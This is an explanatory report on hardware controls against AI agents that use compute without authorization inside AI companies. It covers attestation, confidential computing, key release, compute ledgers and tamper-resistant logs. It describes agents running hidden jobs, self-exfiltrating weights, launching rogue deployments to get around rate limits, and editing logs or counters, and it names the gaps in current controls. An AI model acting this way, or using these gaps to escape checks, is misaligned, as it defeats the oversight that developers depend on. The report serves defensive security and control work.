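# Hardware controls against unauthorized use of compute by AI agents inside AI companies

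## What unauthorized internal compute use means

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, so that it can run commands, edit files and carry a task through many steps without a person directing each one. The companies that build the most capable models use agents for their own research, and an agent often works under an employee's account. For example, an employee might ask an agent to compare three ways of training a small model. The agent writes the code, submits the training runs to a cluster, reads the results and submits more runs. The cluster's records list every run under the employee's name. A cluster is a large group of networked machines that hold accelerators, the chips (such as GPUs or TPUs) built to train and run AI models.

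*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) points out that models meant to automate AI research will need extensive access to company code, training infrastructure and compute. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that the company's staff were already using the model Claude Mythos Preview extensively as an autonomous agent in April 2026, including for work that consumes compute, although the model had no permission to manage access controls. Anthropic concluded that limits on the model's access were not enough on their own to rule out any of the harms it was studying.

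Unauthorized internal compute use occurs when an AI agent uses the company's machines for a purpose that no one with the authority to do so has approved. Companies can look for it in what the agent writes and does or, with hardware controls, in the machines themselves.

### Hidden jobs, stolen weights and rogue deployments

The mildest outcome is a hidden job, which is a computation on a company's machines that no authorized person knows of or has approved. It could be an extra training run, a large data-processing task or something unrelated to AI, such as mining cryptocurrency. A job can be hidden even if the agent did not try to conceal it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, uses a broader term for such conduct, "overreach", in its *Progress Report* (2026). Overreach includes acquiring or using resources that were not meant for the agent.

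Weight exfiltration is the copying of a model's weights, the numbers that define it, to somewhere outside the developer's control. A person or a model can do this, and when a model copies its own weights, it is usually called self-exfiltration. Anthropic describes a sequence in which a model copies weights to an outside server, sets up the software to run them there, and then buys or steals more compute. Only the copying has to involve the developer's own machines, so internal controls have to stop the sequence there. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) notes that even if the model never manages to operate independently, a copy on a poorly protected server gives human thieves another place to steal the weights from.

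In a rogue internal deployment, a model runs on its developer's systems without human knowledge or permission and with reduced safeguards. Anthropic's definition also requires persistence, and classifies deployments that last less than a few days as sabotage of safety research. METR's definition is looser, "a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission", with no minimum duration and no mention of safeguards. METR judged that agents in early 2026 could plausibly have started a minimal deployment in this looser sense. In Anthropic's view, an internal copy, unlike an exfiltrated one, adds little to the risk of theft, so it poses a significant risk only if the model can operate effectively over time.

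Anthropic distinguishes two forms of rogue internal deployment. One is a complete copy of the model running on its own accelerators. The copy takes up memory, draws power and occupies machines that other staff are waiting for. The other is a client with specially privileged access to a model that is already running. The client needs only an API, the interface through which programs send requests to a model, so it does not load a second set of weights or use separate machines. Its calculations run inside a service that the company has approved, and its traces appear in that service's request logs as an unusual volume of traffic or a credential that switches off safeguards for no good reason.

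Different employees would come across these traces. Anthropic says that many of its people could notice unwanted accelerator use through their work, and that a moderate number might notice high volumes of unwanted privileged API traffic. It considers this only weak protection. A complete rogue copy is also a hidden job, because nobody approved the computation. A rogue client may involve no hidden job on the accelerators, in which case a search for unexplained chip use would miss it.

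An agent might use compute without authorization just to finish a task, without plotting against its developer. Anthropic thinks it at least somewhat plausible that a model would launch a rogue deployment for this reason, for example to work around permissions or a rate limit (a cap on how many requests a user may send in a given time). Similarly, it considers an egregious workaround for some obstacle the most likely cause of self-exfiltration. This makes the problem harder for hardware controls in one respect, because the code involved may be ordinary research code that doesn't resemble malicious software.

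Anthropic has listed both deployment outcomes since it began publishing these assessments. They are among the nine pathways to harm in its *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025) and the eight in its August 2026 report, which *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, summarizes. Delaney and colleagues cite two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, that require developers of frontier models to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more specific, requiring signatories to protect against insider threats, including exfiltration and sabotage by models.

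### The layers a job passes through

*NIST HPC Security Working Group* (Guo, 2024) describes a scheme from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that divides a high-performance cluster into four zones, for access, management, computing and data storage. A job that trains a model and saves the result will use all four. To see who could stop an unauthorized job, it helps to follow the job from the account that requests it to the network that carries its output.

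Every request starts from an account and its permissions. A company's security team issues the credentials and decides what each one may do. Logs at this layer record which credential made a request, when, from what device or network address, and whether the rules allowed it. The security team cannot tell from these logs whether an employee or the employee's agent made the request, unless the company gives agents their own identities. Anthropic lists several controls at this layer: a second employee must approve requests for access to model weights (two-party approval), privileged cloud accounts must sign in again every hour, and sensitive systems reject operations from outside approved network locations.

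The scheduler decides which jobs run on which machines, using queues and quotas set by an infrastructure team. For each job, the scheduler records the account, the number of accelerators, the start and end times, the program to run and often a project name. The submitter types in the project name, so it is an unverified claim about the job's purpose. The scheduler also records only the work that passes through it, so computation started on a machine by another route has to be detected at a lower level of the system.

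Host software manages jobs on the machine itself. It consists of the operating system, the drivers that operate the chips, and usually a container system that keeps jobs apart. The company's administrators control all of this software on machines the company owns, but on rented machines a cloud provider may control the lowest part and the company the rest. Host software gives the most detailed view of a job, including the processes it starts, the files it opens and the connections it makes. But anyone with administrator rights can alter what the host reports, so this evidence is only as reliable as the company's control over those rights.

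Firmware, the built-in code that starts a machine and runs its components, sits below the operating system. Manufacturers write and sign it, and the machine's operator installs it. The accelerator can report much about its physical state. In *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (2026), a program collected 20 readings ten times a second from an Nvidia chip on a university cluster. The readings included temperature, power draw, memory use, clock speeds, memory errors and the traffic between the chip and the rest of the machine.

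Such readings are generally called telemetry. Telemetry doesn't show what a calculation is for, and a calculation draws the same power whoever requested it. Telemetry also commonly passes from the chip to its reader through software on the host, and it can be tampered with on the way. For that reason, *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) calls for research on tamper-resistant ways of reading the measurements.

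Results, data and stolen weights all have to leave over the network, which is run by the company's network engineers and, if the machines are rented, the cloud provider. Their equipment can measure the source, destination, volume and timing of traffic, though encryption normally hides the content. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its sensitive environments. Because model weights run to terabytes, this egress limit makes copying them out slower and easier to detect. The company also separates environments of different sensitivity, and it can run automatic tests to confirm that machines that shouldn't be able to exchange traffic can't. An egress limit would not stop a rogue client inside the company, because the client would send its requests over internal connections.

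### Attestation, accounting and classification

Attestation is a signed, hardware-backed statement of which firmware and software a machine has loaded. As the machine starts, a small trusted component called the root of trust helps record a fingerprint of each piece of code. A fingerprint is a short number that changes if the code changes. The root of trust signs the record with a key that the rest of the machine cannot read. A separate computer checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved ones. If they match, the company has good evidence that the machine loaded the software it was supposed to, but no evidence of what instructions that software later received.

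Compute accounting means recording who used which accelerators, for how long and for what, and then checking the record against the machines. For example, a cluster of 1,000 accelerators has 24,000 accelerator-hours available each day. If the scheduler's records account for 21,500 of them but telemetry shows that the chips were busy for 22,300, somebody has to explain the other 800. They might come from a maintenance test, a fault in the records or a hidden job. This comparison can reveal a rogue copy with its own accelerators, but not a rogue client, whose use of the chips appears under the approved service. To catch the client, the company would also have to account for individual requests to the model.

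Workload classification can supply some of the information that accounting lacks by inferring from telemetry what kind of computation a machine is running, such as training or inference (running a finished model to produce answers). *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes a classifier that learned to recognize training from more than 1,400 labeled records of hardware signals. Inside a company, a classifier could flag a job labeled "evaluation" whose power and memory readings look like training.

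### Identified and authorized

An agent might submit three jobs under one researcher's account in an afternoon. The first is a training run that the researcher requested. The second is another training run, which the agent added on its own because the results were unclear. The researcher would have agreed to it if asked. The third is a private copy of a language model, which the agent started because the shared copy has a rate limit. All three jobs carry valid credentials, fit within the researcher's quota, use approved software and run on machines that pass attestation. A perfect hardware record would show exactly what each job was, but to determine which were authorized, an investigator would also need the researcher's instructions and the company's rules on what a researcher may delegate.

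An authorized job can also be missing from the scheduler's records. For example, an engineer may get a manager's agreement and then start a diagnostic program directly on a machine. A compute audit would report that job as unexplained.

Computer security already has terms for part of this. Identification establishes which user or program is making a request, authentication proves it, and authorization determines what that user or program may do. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a NIST draft, asks how these ideas should apply to agents. It asks how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action, how it might convey the intent of its actions, and how to handle authority that a person delegates to an agent working "on behalf of" that person. It also asks whether an agent's identity should be tied to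 specific hardware. Most of these questions are still open. Tying identity to hardware would make it much clearer which agent started a job and on which machine, but it wouldn't show why the agent started it.

A company can narrow the gap by making the scheduler refuse any job that lacks a recorded approval. For this to work, the person approving the job has to understand what it will do. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that most employees using its coding agent automatically approved code changes and simple commands. An automatic approval shows that a person allowed the agent to proceed, but it is little evidence that the person understood what the agent was going to do.

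Hardware controls can establish what ran and where, but whether a job was authorized also depends on who requested it and why. The practical value of these controls therefore depends on how many unauthorized jobs differ from authorized ones in ways the hardware can detect, rather than only in who requested them or why.

### A different suspect

Most research on hardware controls for AI instead aims to check whether companies or states follow rules, which puts the developer itself under suspicion. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, the verifier has to determine what a cluster is doing without trusting its operator's account. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* discusses a proposed international agreement that would restrict training above certain compute thresholds but allow inference, which would require a way to tell the two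 apart. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud providers act as intermediaries for regulators, with legal obligations that include keeping records on their customers.

When the concern is an AI agent, the developer does the checking, and it starts with advantages that an outside verifier rarely has. It wants to know the truth, and it can read the code, install any monitoring it likes and compare what the machines are running with its list of approved jobs. The agent also cannot open a server or swap a chip, which a state hiding a training run could do.

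The developer has two disadvantages. Classifying a workload as training would settle a treaty dispute, but it doesn't establish whether anyone approved the work, and an AI company trains and runs models all day. The agent may also work on the controls themselves. Anthropic lists security and deployment safeguards among the internal uses of Mythos Preview, so a company in that position needs to know who wrote and maintains the software that checks for unauthorized use.

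## Design studies: what hardware attestation can prove

An agent with administrator rights could alter what a machine's software reports, so attestation moves some of the evidence into hardware that ordinary software cannot rewrite. Most public knowledge of attestation comes from design documents, such as manufacturers' technical papers, draft standards and research proposals. They explain what a control should do if everyone builds and configures it correctly. None tests a control against an AI agent inside an AI company, so they can establish what a piece of hardware evidence would mean, but not how often it would reveal unauthorized use of compute.

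### How a machine proves what it loaded

Attestation starts in the chip factory, where the manufacturer burns a secret signing key into each chip. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, a company blog post, describes a key that is never exposed to the host system or the chip's own firmware.

In measured boot, the machine's root of trust runs first at startup. It takes a fingerprint, or measurement, of the first piece of firmware, stores it, and only then lets the firmware run. The firmware does the same for the bootloader (the program that starts the operating system), the bootloader does the same for the core of the operating system, and so on. Because each piece of code is measured and recorded before it runs, a tampered bootloader cannot remove the evidence that it loaded.

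Many servers keep this record in a Trusted Platform Module, a small security chip. The module has a register that software can add to but cannot overwrite. For each new piece of code, the module computes

new value = H(old value ‖ H(code))

where H is the hash function that produces the fingerprints, and ‖ joins two values end to end. The final value depends on every piece of code and on the order in which they loaded. If someone changes one byte of the bootloader, the register ends on a different number, and in practice nobody can find a further change that brings the original number back.

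Measured boot only keeps a record, whereas secure boot stops the machine from running firmware without a valid signature. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that NVIDIA's accelerators run only firmware that the company has signed, and that the hardware then blocks changes to it until the next reset. But *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a genuine signature does not show that the firmware is current or free of known flaws. Attestation is meant to reveal these problems, as well as any changes that somebody with access to the host can make to the accelerator's security settings.

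To check a machine, a verifier sends it a random number. The chip puts this number in a report with its measurements and signs the report. An old report would contain a different number, so a matching number shows that the report is new. The verifier also checks the signature and compares the measurements with a list of approved values. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the fields in the result, including the driver version, the firmware version, whether the measurements match and whether the random number is correct.

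According to Gu and colleagues, the accelerator's signed report covers the device's identity, firmware measurements and current security settings. These all describe the machine rather than any job that later runs on it.

A server needs more than one such check, because its processor and its accelerators come from different makers. Intel describes using two independent verifiers, its own for the processor and NVIDIA's for the accelerator. *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (Kostal, 2026) proposes a common format for the combined result on machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud. The holder of a secret could use this format to confirm that the processor, the virtual machine and the accelerators belong to one trusted system before handing the secret over.

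The comparison is only as reliable as the list of approved values. NVIDIA signs the reference values for its own firmware and drivers and hosts them outside its customers' infrastructure, so administrator rights at an AI company are not enough to change them. The company has to supply the values for everything it builds itself, such as its operating-system images and the software that serves its models. Its agents are likely to be working on that same software.

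### What confidential computing adds

Attestation gives evidence of what a machine loaded, but it doesn't stop an administrator from reading the machine's memory. Confidential computing prevents this with confidential virtual machines, which are simulated computers whose memory the processor encrypts with its own key. Intel and AMD sell processors that can run them. The designers treat human administrators, the host's operating system and the software that manages the virtual machines as possible attackers.

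NVIDIA released the first commercial accelerators with confidential computing in its Hopper generation. They need a confidential virtual machine running on an Intel or AMD processor. The virtual machine and the accelerator agree on keys, and each encrypts its data before placing them in shared memory for the other to collect. The data are unencrypted inside the accelerator, but Gu and colleagues explain that access rules keep the host out of most of its memory.

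The number of accelerators that can share one protected environment depends on the hardware generation. For Hopper, Nertney and Mandakolathur list two options, either a single accelerator or a full server of eight with unencrypted traffic between them. The newer Blackwell generation encrypts that traffic. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises protection for a whole rack with the later Vera Rubin NVL72 system. A frontier training run can use far more accelerators than a rack holds; *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of more than 100,000. To protect such a run from end to end, a company would have to secure the connections between many separate environments.

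Outsiders can inspect only part of the design. Gu and colleagues had to piece it together from patents, presentations and experiments, because NVIDIA has published the code of just one component. The patents and a presentation differ on which processor inside the chip writes the attestation report. The researchers consider this discrepancy harmless to users, but it means that confidence in the report depends partly on trusting NVIDIA.

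The isolation prevents an agent with administrator rights on the host, but none inside the protected environment, from reading the weights of the model running there. This makes weight exfiltration substantially harder. But the isolation also blocks the company's own host-level monitoring, so the company has to build logging into the approved software inside the environment. Cloud customers accept the loss of host-level monitoring because they distrust the operator. An AI company is often both customer and operator, and it benefits from the isolation only if it controls access to the protected environment more strictly than access to the hosts.

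### Releasing a model's key only to approved machines

Suppose that a company stores a model's weights only in encrypted form, and that a separate key service holds the decryption key. To run the model, an inference server would go through these steps:

1. The server starts, and each stage of its software measures the next.
2. The server asks for the key, and the key service replies with a random number.
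3. The processor and the accelerators sign reports containing their measurements and the random number.
4. The verifiers check the signatures and compare the measurements with the approved values.
5. If everything matches, the key service sends the key through an encrypted channel that ends inside the confidential virtual machine.
6. The server decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts to answer requests.

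Companies can already buy the parts for this. NVIDIA describes releasing model keys after attestation as a standard use of its current accelerators, and its documentation explains how to connect a cluster to Trustee, a program that releases secrets according to policies the AI company sets.

If an agent copies the encrypted file to a spare research machine and starts a standard inference program there, the key service withholds the key because the machine does not match the list, and the file stays encrypted. The same would happen on a server outside the company. Conditional key release confines the model to software that the company has approved, which can include request logs and safety filters. This makes a complete rogue copy much harder to run and removes most of the value of a stolen file.

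Even when the protection works perfectly, the company has to trust any approved software that can read the model's weights, because they sit unencrypted in protected memory while the model runs. The protection also doesn't affect a hidden training run that starts from scratch, since such a run needs no key.

An approved machine can also run an approved model for a purpose that nobody approved. If an agent has permission to launch inference servers and launches one more than it should, the measurements match and the key service releases the key. NVIDIA describes the attestation exchange as "typically a one-time startup event", so the exchange does not check what the server does afterward. A rogue client does not have to pass attestation, because it sends its requests to a server that already has the key. As with the scheduler, the company could narrow this gap by making the key service require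 a recorded approval of the specific job as well as matching measurements.

Finally, the check gives the wrong answer if somebody has tampered with the verifier or the approved list. In its documentation, NVIDIA tells customers to set up the verifier in a trusted environment but leaves them to provide one. Attestation also cannot detect harmful code that has been approved. If a harmful change passes review, the company adds the new version to its list, and every machine that runs it will pass the check. A sensible precaution is to bar agents, and the teams whose code is on the list, from approving entries.

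### Certificates for the job itself

Some researchers want hardware evidence to cover the job a machine runs as well as the machine itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by the research organization RAND, describes workload certificates. These are statements signed by the chips themselves, for example that a certain model was produced from certain code and data, or that a certain model generated a given text from a given prompt. They are meant to let states check each other's compliance with a treaty.

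In this design, whoever loads a job declares whether it is training or inference and where in memory the weights and data will be. Secure boot ensures that the machine runs trustworthy system software, which compares the declaration with what the job does. During training, for instance, accelerators repeatedly exchange and combine information to update the weights, so the software can look for that traffic in a job declared as training. It then signs a certificate, or signs a log that an inspector can analyze later.

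Even if every certificate is true, someone could hide compute use by deleting some of them. Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to detect missing certificates. A chip could store a count of the certificates it has issued, in memory that only allows the count to increase. Each certificate could also state how many accelerator-hours it covers, so that the total can be checked against the cluster's known use. More drastically, chips could submit their certificates at regular intervals and lose some of their functions if they received no confirmation.

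Much of the paper deals with inspectors who cannot read the code and may distrust the chips' supplier. Certificates would be easier to use inside a company, where both problems are smaller. When a manager approves a job, the company could record a fingerprint of the code and the model, then later compare it with the one in the certificate. A certificate without a matching approval would point to a hidden job. The comparison would not reveal an approved job whose code does something the manager missed.

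A limited version of workload certificates exists as open-source software, but the complete version is still a research proposal. Baker and colleagues regard identifying deliberately disguised weights and data as an unsolved problem. They also doubt that today's chips are secure enough to rely on. They call the track record of hardware security features "mixed at best", note that leading AI chips lack a region dedicated only to security, and warn that manufacturers usually cannot repair a flaw in the silicon after a chip leaves the factory. In the worst case, robust certificates would require replacing millions of chips.

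O'Gara and colleagues report on an August 2024 workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers. They also treat verifiable reports about training as a research topic, and list tampering, cost and lead time among the open problems. Much of this pessimism comes from assuming that the adversary is a state that owns the chips and wants to cheat. A less robust version might be useful much sooner against an AI agent that controls neither the building nor the supply chain, though nobody has built one for that purpose.

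### RAND's security levels and the SL5 standard

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) introduced a scale for the security of AI developers, based on the literature and interviews with 32 experts. Security Level 1 (SL1) should stop amateurs, SL3 should stop criminal groups and insiders, and SL5 is meant to counter the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo calls for a national effort to reach that level. RAND considered only the theft, copying or imitation of weights, so a developer's level is weak evidence about hidden jobs or rogue clients, which need not involve theft.

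The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security staff from AI companies, is turning the top security level, SL5, into concrete requirements. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published version 0.1 of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* as a preliminary draft in March. They want AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to, so the draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare. It is meant to protect against an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Its main intended user is an AI company close to automating its own research.

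Under the draft, the most capable models stay in "Weight Enclaves", isolated parts of a network with no outside connections. Accelerators in an enclave have to meet several requirements:

- They prove their identity and firmware to other machines, and authenticate each other before exchanging data.
- They accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed.
- They can deny the host access to their memory, even if the host's administrator objects.
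- They run only signed code, including the small programs that make up a job.

Requiring signed code goes well beyond attesting firmware. The company also has to verify attestation continuously, not just at startup, and keep logs that reveal tampering. Two authorized people have to approve sensitive operations on the models or their keys, and a physical limit restricts outgoing bandwidth in case all the other controls fail.

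These rules would stop a complete rogue copy from running inside an enclave unless its code had passed testing and been signed. Thiergart and colleagues deliberately let models write and run research experiments outside the enclaves, in confined environments with limited privileges, and the experiments' code does not need full human review. The draft therefore protects the best models' weights much more strictly than it protects the accelerators that agents use for their daily work. A job hidden among those experiments could still waste compute or train something nobody asked for, although it would have no direct access to the protected weights.

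Signing each program separately does not ensure that a whole job is harmless, since harmless operations can add up to a harmful result. One possible answer that Thiergart and colleagues discuss is task-sequence attestation, in which the accelerator's firmware checks that a job's operations run in an approved order. Ascend-CC, a research design published in 2024 for Huawei's accelerators, demonstrates this without relying on the server's main processor.

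The alternative is to restrict kernels, the small programs that a job launches on an accelerator. Engineers would fuse many kernels into a few larger ones and verify that these cannot leak data, alone or in combination. A company could do this without the chip maker's help, but it would make the company's own software more complicated. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether either approach is feasible for training, inference, fine-tuning and research on the inner workings of models.

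| Control | What it could establish or enforce | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation and conditional key release | Which software a machine loaded; no key for any other machine | On sale |
| Confidential computing on accelerators | The host's administrators cannot read data in use | On sale for up to eight accelerators; NVIDIA advertises a full rack |
| Workload certificates | Which code, data and model produced a result | Limited open-source version; the complete version is research and may need new chips |
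| Task-sequence attestation | A job's operations ran in an approved order | Research design; needs support in the chip's firmware |
| Restricted kernels | A job contains only verified operations | Proposal; needs no help from the chip maker |
| Memory isolation controlled by the accelerator | The host cannot override the protection | Gap in current NVIDIA chips; the SL5 draft expects years of hardware development |

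The draft's other open questions include whether suitable accelerators will be available in time, whether malicious training data can be reliably detected, and whether long-distance links between sites can withstand an attack by a state. Thiergart and colleagues describe misaligned models as a distinct form of insider threat but leave measures specific to such models for later versions. They expect defenses against states to overlap substantially with defenses against these models. This is plausible for the theft of weights but less so for unauthorized jobs, because a foreign spy has little reason to run extra experiments on a victim's cluster.

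### The NIST draft on AI data centers

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy found in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centers, and urged NIST to develop one. Guo and Tomlinson (2026) began that work with *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (NIST SP 800-239), a draft published in July 2026 and open for comment until September 25. The draft analyzes threats and makes basic recommendations, as a foundation for later guidelines. It covers the computing environment and leaves buildings, power, supply chains and personnel to a separate effort.

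Guo and Tomlinson count AI agents as "insiders" because of their autonomy. They also place firmware among the most significant threats, since malicious firmware runs below the operating system and survives its reinstallation. Their main remedy is a hardware root of trust, along with confidential computing to protect data in use. They would combine both with "zero trust", which means the system keeps checking every user, device and request instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network. For a company with agents, the hardware protections and zero trust make more sense together than alone, because attestation at startup shows that a machine started in a good state, and checks on each request can take account of what the agent does next.

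The draft also recommends that a person give final approval for critical actions, such as moving a model into production, but it does not specify how a company should connect that approval to evidence from the hardware. One way would be a rule in the key service, like the one in the example above.

### An adversary without hands

Researchers have published attacks that defeat several kinds of secure hardware when the attacker has physical access to the machine. NVIDIA does not intend its confidential computing to withstand sophisticated physical attacks, and Thiergart and colleagues count that as a gap. The gap is serious if the suspect is a state that owns the data center, but it matters much less if the suspect is an AI agent, provided that the company controls who enters the building and no human helps the agent.

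An agent does not need physical access to exploit flaws that can be attacked remotely. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities discovered during 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. The total does not show how many of these an agent could exploit remotely, but these components need regular security updates like any other software. Guo and Tomlinson also warn that AI speeds up the development of new attacks. An agent may therefore be more capable than most human insiders at attacking software, though less capable at attacks that require physical access.

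Administrators can also maintain servers remotely through the baseboard management controller, a small computer on the motherboard that works independently of the main operating system and can restart the machine, update its firmware and change how it boots. Guo and Tomlinson treat it as a threat for this reason. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that NVIDIA's accelerators block this controller from customers' data and give it only basic information about the card's health. That protects confidentiality, but the company still has to keep agents off the management network, because an agent with the password could do much of what once required a technician in the room.

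### What the controls cost

NVIDIA measured the slowdown from confidential computing by running one large open model, Qwen 3.5, on its Blackwell Ultra hardware at 14 combinations of load and request length. Throughput fell by between 1.0% and 7.5%, with an average of 3.9%. The headline figure in NVIDIA's blog post is 98% of normal performance, which the text qualifies as "up to 98%", but the loss was 2% or less in only two of the 14 cases. On a cluster of 10,000 accelerators, a 3.9% loss would be equivalent to losing 390 of them.

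Those figures are for inference, and the post gives none for training. NVIDIA explains that small units of work lose more performance, because encryption adds a delay each time the processor sends work to the accelerator. Experimental research code may therefore slow down more than a carefully tuned inference service, though NVIDIA did not test this.

The engineering work is harder to estimate. Applications can run unchanged, but the layers beneath them need particular processors, drivers and firmware. The benchmark required changes to two pieces of inference software. Every update also requires new approved values before the updated machines can pass attestation. Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware failures in large AI data centers occur daily and sometimes hourly, and each replacement machine would have to pass attestation before joining a job. An outdated list of approved values could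 hold up an expensive training run, which would put engineers under pressure to make exceptions.

IAPS argues that security is simpler and cheaper to design into a data center than to add later. Thiergart and colleagues also advise starting early with chips, because a buyer can't influence a finished design. Their draft prohibits interactive coding inside the enclaves, so researchers could not type commands directly on a machine that holds the weights. Every change would first have to be tested and signed. For a company that revises its experiments many times a day, that delay could easily slow research more than losing a few percent of throughput would.

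Full confidential mode also makes debugging harder. In this mode, NVIDIA disables a hardware debugging port and the performance counters that engineers use to find out why a program is slow, the latter because they might reveal what the program is doing. A separate development mode restores the counters. Without them, the company also loses measurements that could help it classify workloads and find jobs with false labels. As a compromise, the company could use full confidential mode on the clusters that hold the most valuable weights and keep detailed telemetry on research clusters, where it is more concerned about which jobs are running.

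## Design studies: accounting for compute and outbound data

Compute accounting might reveal an unwanted job on an approved machine, which attestation cannot do. Researchers have mostly written about compute accounting as a tool for treaties, regulation or budgets, so the case for using it against AI agents relies more on argument than on tests.

### Balancing the hours

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the method for a data center that has to show it isn't secretly training a large model. The operator adds up its declared and verified compute use and compares the sum with everything its chips could have done. If too little is left over for a large training run, there was no room for a violation. A company can look for hidden jobs with the same sum:

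accelerator-hours owned = approved jobs + idle time + maintenance + faults + remainder

The remainder should be zero, and anything else calls for an explanation. Suppose that a company owns 10,000 accelerators, which supply 240,000 accelerator-hours a day, and that one day's ledger looks like this:

| Entry | Accelerator-hours | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Approved jobs | 200,000 | Scheduler log, matched with approvals |
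| Idle, no job assigned | 24,000 | Scheduler log and device counters |
| Maintenance | 8,000 | Engineers' work orders |
| Faulty machines | 6,400 | Hardware error logs |
| Unexplained | 1,600 | Scheduler log, no matching approval |
| Total owned | 240,000 | Inventory of machines |

The unexplained hours all come from one allocation, which ran for 20 hours on ten servers with eight accelerators each. The scheduler's log lists the job under a project that closed a month earlier. The job was started with the credential of a coding agent on the evaluation team, so the infrastructure team asks that team's manager about it. She checks the agent's instructions and finds that it reran a finished test because two results disagreed, although nobody had asked it to. Someone is now responsible for the log entry, whether she approves the rerun late or discards it.

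A job that bypassed the scheduler would appear only in the device counters, on machines that the log lists as idle, so the company has to measure idle time directly. If it instead counts every hour without a logged job as idle, the ledger will always balance, even when such a job has run.

Finding a rogue client requires a second ledger for the shared model. The amount of text the model generates in a day should equal the amount it sends to approved clients.

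The company must also choose whether to measure compute in chip-hours or arithmetic operations. Baker and colleagues call chip-hours fairly coarse but familiar, because the industry bills by them. Counting operations gives more detail and might expose an approved job that does far more work than its description implies. But training programs often repeat calculations to save memory. In an example from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an operator declares a training run of 10²⁵ operations when the chips actually performed 1.5 × 10²⁵, and the extra operations are harmless. Baker and colleagues warn that even honest operators may be unable to account for all of their estimated compute use. A company could reasonably keep its accounts in chip-hours and count operations only when it investigates a particular job.

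### Where the numbers come from

The ledger starts from the scheduler's log. If the company rents its machines, the cloud provider also keeps a separate billing record. It is hard to tell a job's purpose from an invoice, but the provider holds the original outside the AI company.

Device counters show whether chips were working. Heim and colleagues explain that chip makers' monitoring tools measure which cores are active, whether they are running at full capacity, and how much data moves to and from the accelerator's memory. Whoever uses these measurements still has to decide what counts as idle. *The Missing Adapter Layer for Research Computing* (2026) describes a design for sharing machines among academic researchers. The design samples each machine once a minute and classes it as idle if use stays below 5% for 30 minutes.

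Power meters can measure a rack of servers without any software on the servers, but their readings don't cleanly separate busy chips from idle ones. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) distinguishes a chip with no active program from one that has a program loaded but is waiting for work, and the waiting chip still draws elevated power. This makes it harder to estimate from power readings how much computation took place. It may help with finding hidden jobs, because a rogue copy of a model that is waiting for its next request should still draw more power than a chip with no active program.

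These records differ most in who can change them. An agent with administrator rights might be able to edit a server's counters or the scheduler's log, but it is unlikely to have access to the cloud provider's invoices or the building's power meters. When a record the agent could have edited agrees with one it couldn't, the company has good reason to believe both. Anthropic logs all of its models' activity during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), which it says allows later investigations "absent tampering".

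Tamper-resistant logging extends the same protection to records that start on a machine an agent can reach. The machine sends each entry straight to a separate log server, which accepts new entries but no changes or deletions. The server chains the entries' fingerprints together, as a Trusted Platform Module does during measured boot, so altering an old entry changes every later fingerprint. A second system, under different administrators, keeps copies of recent fingerprints for comparison. If every machine also numbers its entries and reports at fixed intervals, missing entries leave visible gaps. The log preserves whatever a machine reported, even if it was false, so the company still needs the meters and invoices.

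*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) would move the compute count into hardware. It considers a developer with its own data center that claims to use 80% of its compute for inference and 20% for training, when the entire facility is working on one large training run. The paper sketches a possible design in which a secure component beside each accelerator, called the Interlock, would keep a running tally of the operations the chip performed. The Interlock would also track which inputs contributed to each result, so that earlier work could not be left out of the total. Input tracking is meant to catch a dishonest developer, so a company that only wants to check on its own agents could do without it. The company could instead compare the scheduler's log with a simple count on each chip that the server's administrators cannot reset.

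### The lack of a standard

Companies that want to keep such a ledger have to write most of their own rules, because compute accounting has no generally accepted standard, according to CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. Many large companies have built their own systems to log and label compute by project, and the big cloud providers offer tools for tracking usage. But record-keeping can differ even between divisions of the same company, and many software tools estimate compute instead of measuring it. CSET contrasts this with finance, where a company can combine its accounts from several banks because the banks follow shared principles.

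CSET wants a standard so that companies can manage their budgets and outsiders can study emissions, access to compute and the risks of larger models. It does not discuss hidden jobs, but the inconsistency it describes would make them harder to find. If one division counts a reserved but unused chip as idle and another counts it as busy, the combined ledger will show a remainder that unauthorized use did not cause.

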